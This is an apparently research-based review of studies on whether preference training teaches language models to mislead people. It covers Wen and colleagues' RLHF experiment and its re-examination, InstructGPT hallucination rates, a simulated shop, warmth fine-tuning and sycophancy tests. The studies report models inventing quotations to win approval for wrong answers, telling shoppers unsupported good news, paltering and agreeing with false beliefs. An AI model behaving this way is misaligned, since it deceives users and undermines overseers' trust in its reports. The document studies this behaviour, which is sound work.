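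Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether it chose the right option. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. This version's explanations were generally unconvincing and often left judges unsure, which makes sense because the reward didn't depend on them. The comparison suggests that the model learned to mislead because of the imperfect reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

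### How the model argued for wrong answers

The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer it was defending before training, and judges found it more convincing afterwards. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money, and supported this with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The judge agreed, mentioning the statistics as a reason.

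In other arguments, the model quoted real passages from the story. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. The trained model wrongly chose aliens and quoted passages that seemed to support this, and the judge thought it had provided the evidence needed. Judges in a hurry can catch an invented quotation by searching the story for it, but searching for a real one would only confirm that it appears there.

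RLHF also made the arguments more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which alerted judges to the problem. Afterwards, it tended to defend one option throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect became subtler.

The slanted summary of the heart-failure trial also came from selective quotation. But in that example the user hoped for a particular conclusion, whereas the questions about the stories favoured neither answer and the judges earned more for finding the truth. The experiment therefore bears on whether training rewards answers that sound right, but not on whether it rewards answers the asker hopes to hear.

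The programming task had no source text to misrepresent. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This leniency was deliberate, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check code with a few simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that judges wrote.

### What the re-examination found in the code

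*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* began as a plan to extend the experiment to AI feedback. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first re-ran the published code for the stories with the general reward model and got the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy drifted down.

They also noticed that in each run the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model released with the paper already answered B in 88.5% of cases. Wen and colleagues hadn't known about this.

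A model that gives the same letter to nearly every question is making little use of the story. A likely reason, found by Chandna and colleagues, is that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code kept less than an eighth of that number.

To estimate how often the cuts removed necessary information, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story. It judged that the shortened version lacked the information needed to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples. This estimate relies on an AI judge, but GPT-4o chose the right answer 95% of the time when it had the full story.

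The reward model had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both the general and the task-specific versions received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific version had also learned from human evaluations without seeing the relevant stories. It could learn which arguments people tended to believe, but could not check an argument against the text.

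Under these conditions, the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. The model could still earn more reward by arguing better for whichever letter it gave. Chandna and colleagues think this is why it learned to be persuasive. They regard both omissions as bugs that a developer would normally fix.

This account doesn't fully explain why accuracy rose under the perfect reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have learned from the roughly one in ten questions it could answer, or from clues in the wording of the options. Some improvement may therefore have been possible without the full text, but the two imperfect rewards didn't produce it.

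### Training with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts to make the model write out its reasoning before answering and to give the reward model clearer instructions for judging correctness.

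Accuracy now rose with reward, from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The model also favoured one letter less heavily.

Since three things had changed at once, they ran an ablation, a test that undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but, as in the original experiment, withheld the story from the reward model and cut the model's own copy short. Accuracy dropped back to near chance, which shows how much the full story had helped. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

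This result doesn't fit well with their summary, which attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing text. If that were the whole cause, removing the text again should have brought the pattern back. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but the researchers didn't test the two changes separately. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, since it disappears with a different model or with modestly more realistic prompts.

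The ablation also doesn't show that the model stopped learning to mislead people. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by less than two points, from just above chance to chance. The main finding was that approval of wrong answers rose. A model whose accuracy stays at chance throughout training could still become more persuasive, and testing for that would require human judges.

The new prompts may also have given the reward model some indirect information about the story. They describe a tool that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. If that tool was running during the ablation, the reward model could penalise invented quotations without access to the story, although accurate quotations chosen selectively would still pass the check.

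Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have no approval rates to compare with the original ones. They also did not re-run the version with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise, though they expect it to have the same problems. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics chips about three days, and they had a tight academic budget.

For the programming task, they ran some smaller checks but no full training runs. The code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that people struggle to read. They did not expect these limits to explain most of the effect on that task.

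### The original authors' reply

Wen's team answered these criticisms in a statement published with the re-examination that Chandna and colleagues posted online in December 2025. (The 2026 version for the ICLR machine-learning conference omits the statement.) They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to simulate realistic supervision, because people with limited time can't check a long reference for every answer. They said the flaws in the reward were part of the design, and that the deception was unintended in the sense that they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for deceiving them. They added that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem.

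The reply conflicts with the paper's description of its pipeline as standard, since readers would expect a standard reward model to be given the story each question was about. Wen and colleagues list the reward model's inputs in an appendix, and the story isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission or its likely effect.

Chandna and colleagues also object to the precedent that Wen's team cited in its reply. In that earlier research, human judges lacked the full story too, but they had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. The reward model in the disputed experiment had neither.

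The design is still partly defensible as a simulation of hurried raters, because labels from raters who never open the source could teach a reward model to favour persuasive arguments even if the model had the source. GopherCite's reward model also received only part of its source, the quotation. But a reward model that never receives the story can't learn to check arguments against it, however the raters label them.

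The shortened stories are harder to defend on these grounds, because raters' lack of time is no reason to withhold text from the model that writes the answer. A user who uploads a trial report normally gives the model the whole report, and since Llama 3.1, even small open models have been able to read documents many times longer than these stories.

The closest everyday equivalent may be retrieval-augmented generation when the software fails to fetch the relevant passage, leaving the model with a question and only part of a document. A reward model that gives justified refusals low scores, as several do, would then train the model to invent an answer. In the story experiment, the model couldn't refuse because it had to choose one of the two options and defend it.

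### How much of the finding survives

The human results still stand despite the criticism, since no one has shown that the judges' decisions were miscounted or that the trained arguments were less misleading than reported. They show that a model trained with a reward model that has no access to the source can learn to mislead people who have access to it but little time. This outcome wasn't inevitable, because the judges could have searched the story and rejected arguments that only had to satisfy a grader without it.

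The claim that standard RLHF has this effect is much weaker than it first appeared. The experiment tested an extreme case, and the 24-point rise is a poor guide to what happens when a model can read its source. Chandna and colleagues think the problems they found probably inflated the reported effects considerably. But they accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible, especially for future models. They question how often that incentive takes effect when paid annotators give the feedback, rather than users rating their own conversations.

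Sorting the runs by who had the story shows which case is still missing.

| | Reward model has the story | Reward model does not have the story |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the whole story | Chandna and colleagues: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Neither team tested this |
| Model has only the opening | Neither team tested this | Wen and colleagues: accuracy stayed near chance and judges approved more wrong answers. Ablation with a newer model and prompts: accuracy near chance, no human judges |

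The top-right case is the most relevant to raters who skip the source, because the model can find the right answer but the reward doesn't depend on it. The outcome is hard to predict. The right answer may be easier to argue for when the story contains plenty of evidence for it, and then a reward for convincing arguments would also improve accuracy. But a model that has the whole story can also choose better quotations for a wrong answer, and the reward model could not detect what those quotations left out.

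## Comparisons of models at different stages of training

Developers often keep a copy of a model from each stage of training, so researchers can also look for an effect of preference training in existing models. They can give the copies from before and after preference training the same documents and questions, and count how often each misstates the text.

If a model makes more mistakes after preference training than before it, something about that stage probably caused the increase, but it is harder to tell what. Preference training can make answers longer, warmer or more assertive, and it exposes the model to new data. Any of these changes could raise the error rate even if raters checked every source. The choice of the earlier version also matters, because a comparison with the raw pretrained model mixes the effects of preference training with those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

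### InstructGPT and its two baselines

InstructGPT's results depend heavily on which model it is compared with. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors checked answers to customers' prompts for closed-domain hallucinations. Ouyang and colleagues reported rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. OpenAI's customer announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also described the new models as making up facts less often than GPT-3.

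The figures that OpenAI gave in the announcement, which combine models of different sizes, also cover the SFT model.

| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with content absent from the input | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The RLHF model had fewer closed-domain hallucinations than GPT-3, but more than twice as many as the SFT model. On TruthfulQA, which involves no source documents, it scored twice as high as the SFT model. So the RLHF model was more truthful about the world than the SFT model, but less faithful to the text it was given.

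GPT-3 is a poor baseline because it often didn't attempt the task. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. A model that ignores a request for a summary will produce text that isn't in the source. SFT seems to have largely fixed this, so the fall from GPT-3's 41% is weak evidence of what the model learned from raters' preferences.

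The SFT model is a better baseline, but RLHF started from a different model. OpenAI trained the SFT model for 16 passes through the example answers. It trained the starting model for RLHF for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. That starting model may already have invented more than the SFT model did, in which case RLHF caused less of the difference than the table suggests.

The announcement gives a figure of 17.2% and the paper gives 21%, both well above 7.8%. Neither document explains the difference, but OpenAI trained one version of the model with RLHF alone and another with pretraining text mixed into the RLHF stage, so the two figures may describe different versions.

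Length could account for much of the gap. Contractors marked a whole answer as hallucinated or not, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. If every sentence carried the same small risk of an invention, answers 2.3 times as long as the SFT model's would raise the rate from 7.8% to 17.2%. A large difference in length is plausible, because Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their SFT model was writing very short or broken responses in a separate test of toxic language. Readers of longer answers would still get more invented content, but the cause would be a preference for detail, and raters might not have preferred the inventions themselves.

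Raters may also have noticed invented details and accepted them, since they put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only in the final evaluations. Under the instructions for those evaluations, a summary should not include details missing from the input, and an answer to a question with a false premise should refute the premise. Raters could still prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, but not on high-stakes subjects such as medicine or law.

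A contractor could therefore have noticed an invented detail in an answer during training, ranked that answer first because it was more helpful, and then counted the same detail as a hallucination in the final evaluation. If this happened often, a different order of priorities might have prevented the rise, but more careful checking would not have.

InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before saying that there was no scientific evidence for them. GPT-3 also accepted the premise and wrote a dialogue about socks and enlightenment. OpenAI chose this prompt to illustrate a weakness, so it can't show how common the problem was, but GPT-3's answer shows that a model can accept a false premise without preference training. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT accepted false premises because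 few of its training prompts contained them.

### Questions about a passage

Ouyang and colleagues also ran standard reading tests at each stage. In SQuADv2, a model answers a question from a background passage, or replies "Not in background" if the passage lacks the answer. In QuAC, the model answers a series of questions about a passage, and DROP requires some counting or arithmetic. The scores below, out of 100, are for the largest models and measure how closely an answer's words match a reference answer.

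| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The model trained with RLHF alone did worse than both GPT-3 and the SFT model on all three tests. Style probably explains some of the gap, because a model that has learned to reply in full, polite sentences loses marks when the reference answer is two words, even if its answer matches the passage. But even when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, which show how brief an answer should be, the RLHF-only model scored 52 on SQuADv2, compared with 66 for the SFT model.

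Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF stage recovered most of the loss. With worked examples, this version, which the paper calls InstructGPT, scored 70 on SQuADv2, the same as GPT-3. The fix left the raters, their instructions and the reward model unchanged, so the lower scores may have come largely from the model losing skills it had learned in pretraining. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model was less effective. In the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the scores.

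These tests have short answers that somebody can mark as right or wrong. They would detect a model that misread the percentage of patients admitted to hospital, but not one that reported every percentage correctly and left out the main outcome.

### A shop where only the assistant sees the product details

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that training can push answers towards what the asker hopes to hear. In a simulated shop, the researchers gave an assistant a table of facts about three products. The shopper could see only the prices and wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Depending on the test, the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or didn't mention it. The researchers varied the cheapest product because the shopper would be happiest to find the feature there, which gave the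 assistant the most to gain from a false claim.

They used 3,600 scenarios to compare models before and after RLHF that aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. An AI judge recorded whether the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, claimed that it didn't, or expressed uncertainty. The results below are for Llama-3-8b, a small open model.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before and after RLHF | Claimed it was absent, before and after RLHF |
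|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5%, 97.8% | 3.7%, 1.2% |
| Not stated | 20.9%, 84.5% | 16.8%, 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8%, 67.9% | 61.9%, 25.8% |

The middle row covers cases where the table didn't mention the feature. Before RLHF, the model made unsupported claims in both directions at similar rates. After RLHF, unsupported good news was four times as common and unsupported bad news became rarer. The errors moved towards what the shopper wanted, which a general decline in reading ability would not produce, so these are bent answers in the sense used here.

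The bottom row is more serious, because there the assistant had the correct answer in its input and still told most shoppers the opposite. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increases deception most when the truth is unknown. The odds of a false positive claim rose about 21-fold when the table left the feature unstated and about 16-fold when it showed that the feature was absent. However, the rate of false claims grew more when the feature was shown to be absent (almost sixfold) than when it was unstated (about fourfold).

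The story experiment did not include a case in which the model has the source and the person it is trying to satisfy does not. The shop setting is close to that case, and there the model mostly used its freedom to please the person.

### Did the model know better?

A model might make false claims because training has confused it about the table. To check, Liang and colleagues also put the facts to the model as multiple-choice questions, and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth:

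index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. An honest model has an r near 1, and a systematic liar, which asserts whatever it believes to be false, has an r near −1. Both have an index near 0. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are barely correlated with its beliefs.

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues found that the model had become less likely to report the truth, although its ability to recognise what was true had not worsened much. Training a model to read better would therefore not help if it already reads the table correctly.

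When a model answers yes to almost everything, though, its claims barely vary, and a quantity that barely varies tends to correlate weakly with anything else. A high index therefore doesn't show whether the model is indifferent to truth or has learned to oversell. The table of claims is better evidence on this question, and it suggests overselling.

### Misleading with true statements

Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Their example is an assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. The slanted summary of the heart-failure trial misleads in the same way.

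In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF, more than any of the other three kinds of misleading language the researchers measured. They also estimated how much worse a shopper's purchase turned out when the assistant's answer contained each kind. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale after RLHF, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at about 0.55. These estimates are correlations, and the assistant may have paltered more often about products that were bad choices anyway.

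An AI judge identified the paltering, which people find hard to recognise. In the researchers' human studies, participants barely agreed on whether an answer contained any of the four kinds of misleading language. The AI judge matched the majority view 70 to 90% of the time, and every time when at least 80% of participants agreed. The figures for paltering are therefore less reliable than those for false claims about a feature, which are much easier to recognise.

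The shop is also an extreme setting because the tests closely resembled the training, in which the models had learned to please shoppers. Paltering rose by 7.9% on the researchers' broader set of 2,400 scenarios, which covered 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% on political questions. Commercial developers also combine user satisfaction with other rewards, including rewards for correct answers. The effects on an assistant with this more balanced training could be much smaller than in the experiment, where immediate satisfaction dominated.

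### Changes that begin in supervised fine-tuning

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model cannot show whether preference training or an earlier stage caused a change. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) therefore tested four small open models at three points: before any fine-tuning, after SFT, and after either reinforcement learning or DPO. The study used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. Both preference methods started from the same SFT model, which avoids the mismatch in the InstructGPT comparison.

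Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by 25% on average between the first and last points in training, mostly during SFT. The questions had no source text, so the result concerns truth, not faithfulness to a source.

Raters may have contributed to the fall, because Li and colleagues used SFT to train the models to imitate the answers that people had chosen in the comparisons. Raters' preferences therefore influenced the models before any reward model or reinforcement learning. In InstructGPT's SFT stage, by contrast, the model imitated answers that contractors had written as good examples. So a model tested after SFT is a baseline free of preference data in some studies but not in others.

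Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly during SFT. The researchers suggested sycophancy as an explanation but didn't measure it, although people sometimes cite the paper as evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy.

A simpler possibility is that the models had merely become more inclined to say "yes". That would make them look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on another, which asked whether various actions were morally wrong. All of the actions were wrong, and the share of incorrect "no" answers fell from 57% to about 40%, which the paper reports as an improvement in ethics. Including statements that deserved the opposite answer would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

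For one measure, privacy, most of the harm did come from the preference stage. Li and colleagues gave models personal details such as phone numbers, told them to keep the details private, and then asked for them. Models revealed the details more often after reinforcement learning or DPO. The researchers' explanation is that comparisons about helpfulness teach a model to comply with the latest request. If they are right, a model might also comply with a request for a slanted summary even when that means misrepresenting the document it was given earlier, although they didn't test this.

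### What a warmer style does on its own

The effects of style are difficult to separate from those of preference training, because raters may reward a pleasant manner. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) changed the style without using preferences. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then used SFT to train five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

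The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. When they also expressed emotion, it was 12.1 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

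- **Length.** The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. Allowing for this reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.
- **Lost ability.** The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one, which lost ground on the knowledge test.
- **Fine-tuning in general.** The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

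Simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Together, these checks are good evidence that warmth itself caused the errors.

No rater chose a false answer anywhere in this training, and the rewritten replies were supposed to contain the same information as the originals. Preference training could therefore increase agreement with false beliefs indirectly, if raters reward a warm manner and the agreement comes with it. It isn't certain that raters reward warmth, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone made no significant difference to how people rated an assistant's replies.

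The original models in this experiment were finished assistants, so the warmth training came after whatever preference training their developers had used. The tests also contained no documents. A warm model might contradict a user more readily when the correct answer is in a report they both have. It might also soften a trial's bad results for a patient who had hoped the drug would work.

### Errors that need no human raters

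Training and tests can also teach models to invent things even when nobody judges how convincing an answer sounds. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues trace the problem first to pretraining. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

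The second cause Kalai and colleagues identify is the way developers test models. Most well-known tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If developers choose training methods that raise these scores, they favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest instructing the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

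The argument about pretraining applies poorly to summaries, because a trial report in the model's input supplies the facts that the model would otherwise have to remember. The argument about tests applies better, because a model trained to guess will tend to answer a user's question even when the report doesn't, and even if raters never preferred such answers.

However, guessing alone doesn't explain why errors would favour the asker. In the simulated shop, the strong bias towards good news appeared only after training for satisfaction.

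Rewarding correct answers can also let a model misuse its sources. The researchers who developed VERITAS, a training method for AI search agents, examined an agent trained with rewards for correct final answers and found that its written reasoning did not reliably follow from the pages it had retrieved. Such a reward gives the agent no reason to read carefully if it remembers the answer from pretraining, or if it can misread a page and still reach the right conclusion. If asked whether the heart-failure drug reduced hospital admissions overall, the agent would receive full reward for correctly answering "no" even if it had taken that answer from the wrong part of the report.

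Asking a model to reason before it answers does not reliably fix the problem either. When Liang and colleagues did this with a range of models, paltering became more common, rising by 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier and, unlike current models, most had not learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so newer models may behave differently.

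## Controlled tests: what models do when the user and the source disagree

Copies of a model from different stages of training differ in many ways. Researchers can avoid this by testing one finished model and changing a single sentence of the prompt. These tests can show what the model responds to, but not which stage of training produced the behaviour. If models agree with users to please them, a false claim should influence the model most when the user makes it.

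In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that four recent commercial models accepted a false claim more often when the prompt credited it to an expert or a textbook than when the user asserted it. The researchers argue that agreeing with a user's false belief is a failure of in-context updating, in which the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight. However, none of their main tests supplied a document, and few tests do.

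### The same false claim from different sources

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Each first answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. For questions a model got right, the researchers then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as the most plausible.

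The versions differed only in where the claim came from. In one, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others, the user reported the view of a friend, a professor, a standard textbook or several independent sources that agreed. In another, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer.

The credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. The user still had more influence than a friend or stranger with no credentials. Models also followed a source more when the prompt stated a higher past accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%).

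Most models were nearly as likely to accept a wrong answer when the user only said a tool had returned it as when the tool really had. Except for the real tool output, every view attributed to a source, such as a professor or textbook, reached the model only through the user's message, so a model that accepted it was also relying on the user's report. The experiment therefore mostly varies how much support a user offers for a claim, which complicates the comparison between user and source.

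The researchers also tested what happens when the user and the source disagree. For example, a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user another. When models changed their answer, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This comparison excludes cases where a model ignored both and kept its correct answer.

### When the user can't see the answer

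A model that agrees only to please the user should agree less when the user will never see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models had registered the instruction, since they could say who would see the answer and used that information in a side task where it affected how many points they earned.

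However, the model was told in both versions that its score depended only on factual correctness. The test varied whether the user could see the answer, but gave the model no incentive to win the user's approval. A model that had learned from raters to agree with users could also keep doing so when the user can't see the answer.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, also found that the audience made little difference to the answers of 14 open models. They attached correct and incorrect opinions to 42,000 factual questions, in 21 wordings. Accuracy was almost the same whether the user added "I will be evaluating your response" or professed trust in the AI's expertise. Claiming to be an expert or asking the model not to disappoint also had little effect, and accuracy varied by at most two percentage points within each group of wordings. How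 confident the user sounded and whom they credited with the opinion mattered more.

The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points below the rate without any opinion. Crediting the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues attribute the effect to presenting the opinion as one the user and model share. A simpler explanation is that the wording changes the question, since a model that has just read what "we" think can answer by repeating it.

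### Resisting the user and resisting the source

A model could resist users' false claims because it judges evidence well or because it rarely changes its answers at all. To distinguish the two, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added questions that a model had first answered wrongly and paired them with claims that supported the right answer. These questions made up half of those behind the figures below.

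| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but nearly three-quarters of the time it also didn't adopt the credible source's answer. Neither pattern is clearly better. If half the claims are right, a model that adopts right and wrong claims at the same rate will be right about half the time, whether that rate is 27% or 98%. A good model would adopt right claims more often than wrong ones, but these averages don't show whether either model did.

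Instructions that warned models against agreeing with users had a similar drawback. They reduced both agreement with the user and acceptance of credible sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). A model that rarely revises its answers is also a problem for someone who wants a summary, because it might rely on what it learned about similar drugs instead of the trial report it was given.

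Warnings can also make a model vaguer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions, which the models could also answer with "uncertain". When the user expressed a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 5.2 percentage points. Telling the model to judge independently raised accuracy by up to 7.2 points for Qwen, but did not raise it for DeepSeek or Doubao, which changed many correct answers to "uncertain".

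### Removing the weights that support agreement

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad next looked for a shared mechanism inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user, and scored every eligible weight w (one of the numbers a model learns in training) by the average of

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the answer that gave in. This estimates how much ℓ would rise if w were zero, so a high score marks a weight whose removal should make giving in less likely. They set aside weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest, or about one in ten million.

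| Measure | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to the user's opinion or doubt | 57.4%, 37.5% | 51.3%, 29.4% |
| Gave in to the user's wish for an answer | 57.7%, 38.7% | 73.6%, 36.0% |
| Shift towards a user's wrong answer (log-odds) | 5.59, 3.63 | 16.37, 9.42 |
| Shift towards a reliable source's right answer (log-odds) | 6.14, 2.86 | 24.86, 18.72 |
| Correct answers in a yes-or-no reading test | 85.0%, 84.4% | 82.2%, 82.6% |

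Zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Zeroing the targeted weights made both models less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. In Llama, the shift towards a source's correct answer fell by 53%, more than the 35% fall for a user's wrong answer. In Qwen, the falls were 25% and 42% respectively.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples in which a reliable source had changed the model's answer. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples recovered 70 to 85% of its weights, so the two behaviours share some weights but also depend on separate ones.

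In the last row of the table, removing these weights made the models less likely to accept claims but left their reading scores almost unchanged, which suggests that accepting a claim and understanding a passage are partly separate abilities. The removal also did not consistently change how much the models flattered users' work or how readily they accepted a user's framing of a situation. Asking "how this trial shows the drug works" frames the task without proposing an answer to a factual question, so a different mechanism might produce the slanted summary.

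### How far this undermines the approval-seeking account

These results make it less likely that models agree because they expect the user to reward them, but the results are much weaker evidence against preference training as the cause. Raters who favour agreement could teach a model to accept claims in its prompt generally, and such a model would follow professors as well as users. The four commercial models had finished training, so the experiments can't show how readily they accepted claims beforehand. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad present their account as a refinement of research that traces sycophancy to human preferences.

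The results for wishes also fit poorly with the idea that models are weighing evidence. In this condition, users said they really wanted a particular option to be the answer, or that it would make their argument work. A user's hopes are not evidence about a science question, yet Llama gave in to wishes as often as to opinions and doubts, and Qwen did so more often (74% against 51%). This is consistent with the suspicion that models tell users what they hope to hear.

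Some of the wishes were nearly instructions, such as "Please let it be" followed by the option, so the models may have been following a request. A prompt telling the model to guard against sycophancy cut the rate for wishes from 58% to 4% in Llama, but in Qwen the rate fell only to 42%. Whether the model is following a request or trying to please the user may matter little for a slanted summary, because the request itself contains the conclusion the user wants.

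### Leading questions about a supplied text

Adopting a claim attributed to a source differs from accurately reporting a long text. When a professor endorses option B, the model accepts or rejects one claim. When it summarises the heart-failure report, it has to find the main outcome and decide how prominently to mention it. It could accept every sentence of the report as true and still produce the distorted summary.

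Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, ran the test closest to that example. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of randomised trials of a treatment, usually a handful averaging 231 words each. They then asked paired questions, such as whether the treatment works and whether it does not work. An AI judge recorded whether, according to each answer, the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, left it the same or had an uncertain effect. Since the evidence was identical, each model should have reached the same conclusion in both answers.

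The answers to positively and negatively worded versions of a question agreed in 72.0% of the pairs. Answers to the same positive question asked twice agreed 76.2% of the time, so ordinary variation accounted for about 24 points of disagreement and the change in wording added about four. In conversations where the user kept pressing one view over four turns, the gap was nearly eight points (70.7% against 78.4%). Wording had the largest effect on questions about how effective or ineffective a treatment was.

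The effect is fairly small, but asking whether a drug does "not work" barely reveals what the user hopes to hear. The study also measured disagreement between answers, not whether each answer favoured the wording of its question, so some models could have overcorrected.

The trials and figures cited in answers to oppositely worded questions overlapped about as much as those cited in two answers to the same question, which gives little sign of widespread selective quotation. But if the wording changed only a few answers in a hundred, a difference in what those answers quoted would hardly affect the average overlap.

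*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models and found larger effects from leading questions. The models read short case descriptions from law, medicine and finance, and had to classify the problem or choose a diagnosis. In one case, a person wanted to sue a national chain whose local branch had closed and asked whom to name in the claim. The right category was "courts", but a misleading question suggested "consumer".

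The models answered neutral multiple-choice questions correctly 55 to 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 70 and 90% when the question named the right option. When a plain question named a wrong option, Llama-3.1-8B was right 34% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 61%, so size seems to have helped.

When Kim and colleagues kept the question neutral but told the model to base its answer on a detail favouring the wrong option, accuracy was 67 to 85%, well above the neutral baseline. A misleading hint shouldn't help, so something about the neutral wording may have lowered that baseline. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

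### When the user disputes the text

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a user who openly rejected what a text said, rather than only implying a view through a leading question. The texts came from the US National Climate Assessment, which assigns each finding a confidence level from low to very high. Nineteen open models had to state that level for 770 claims.

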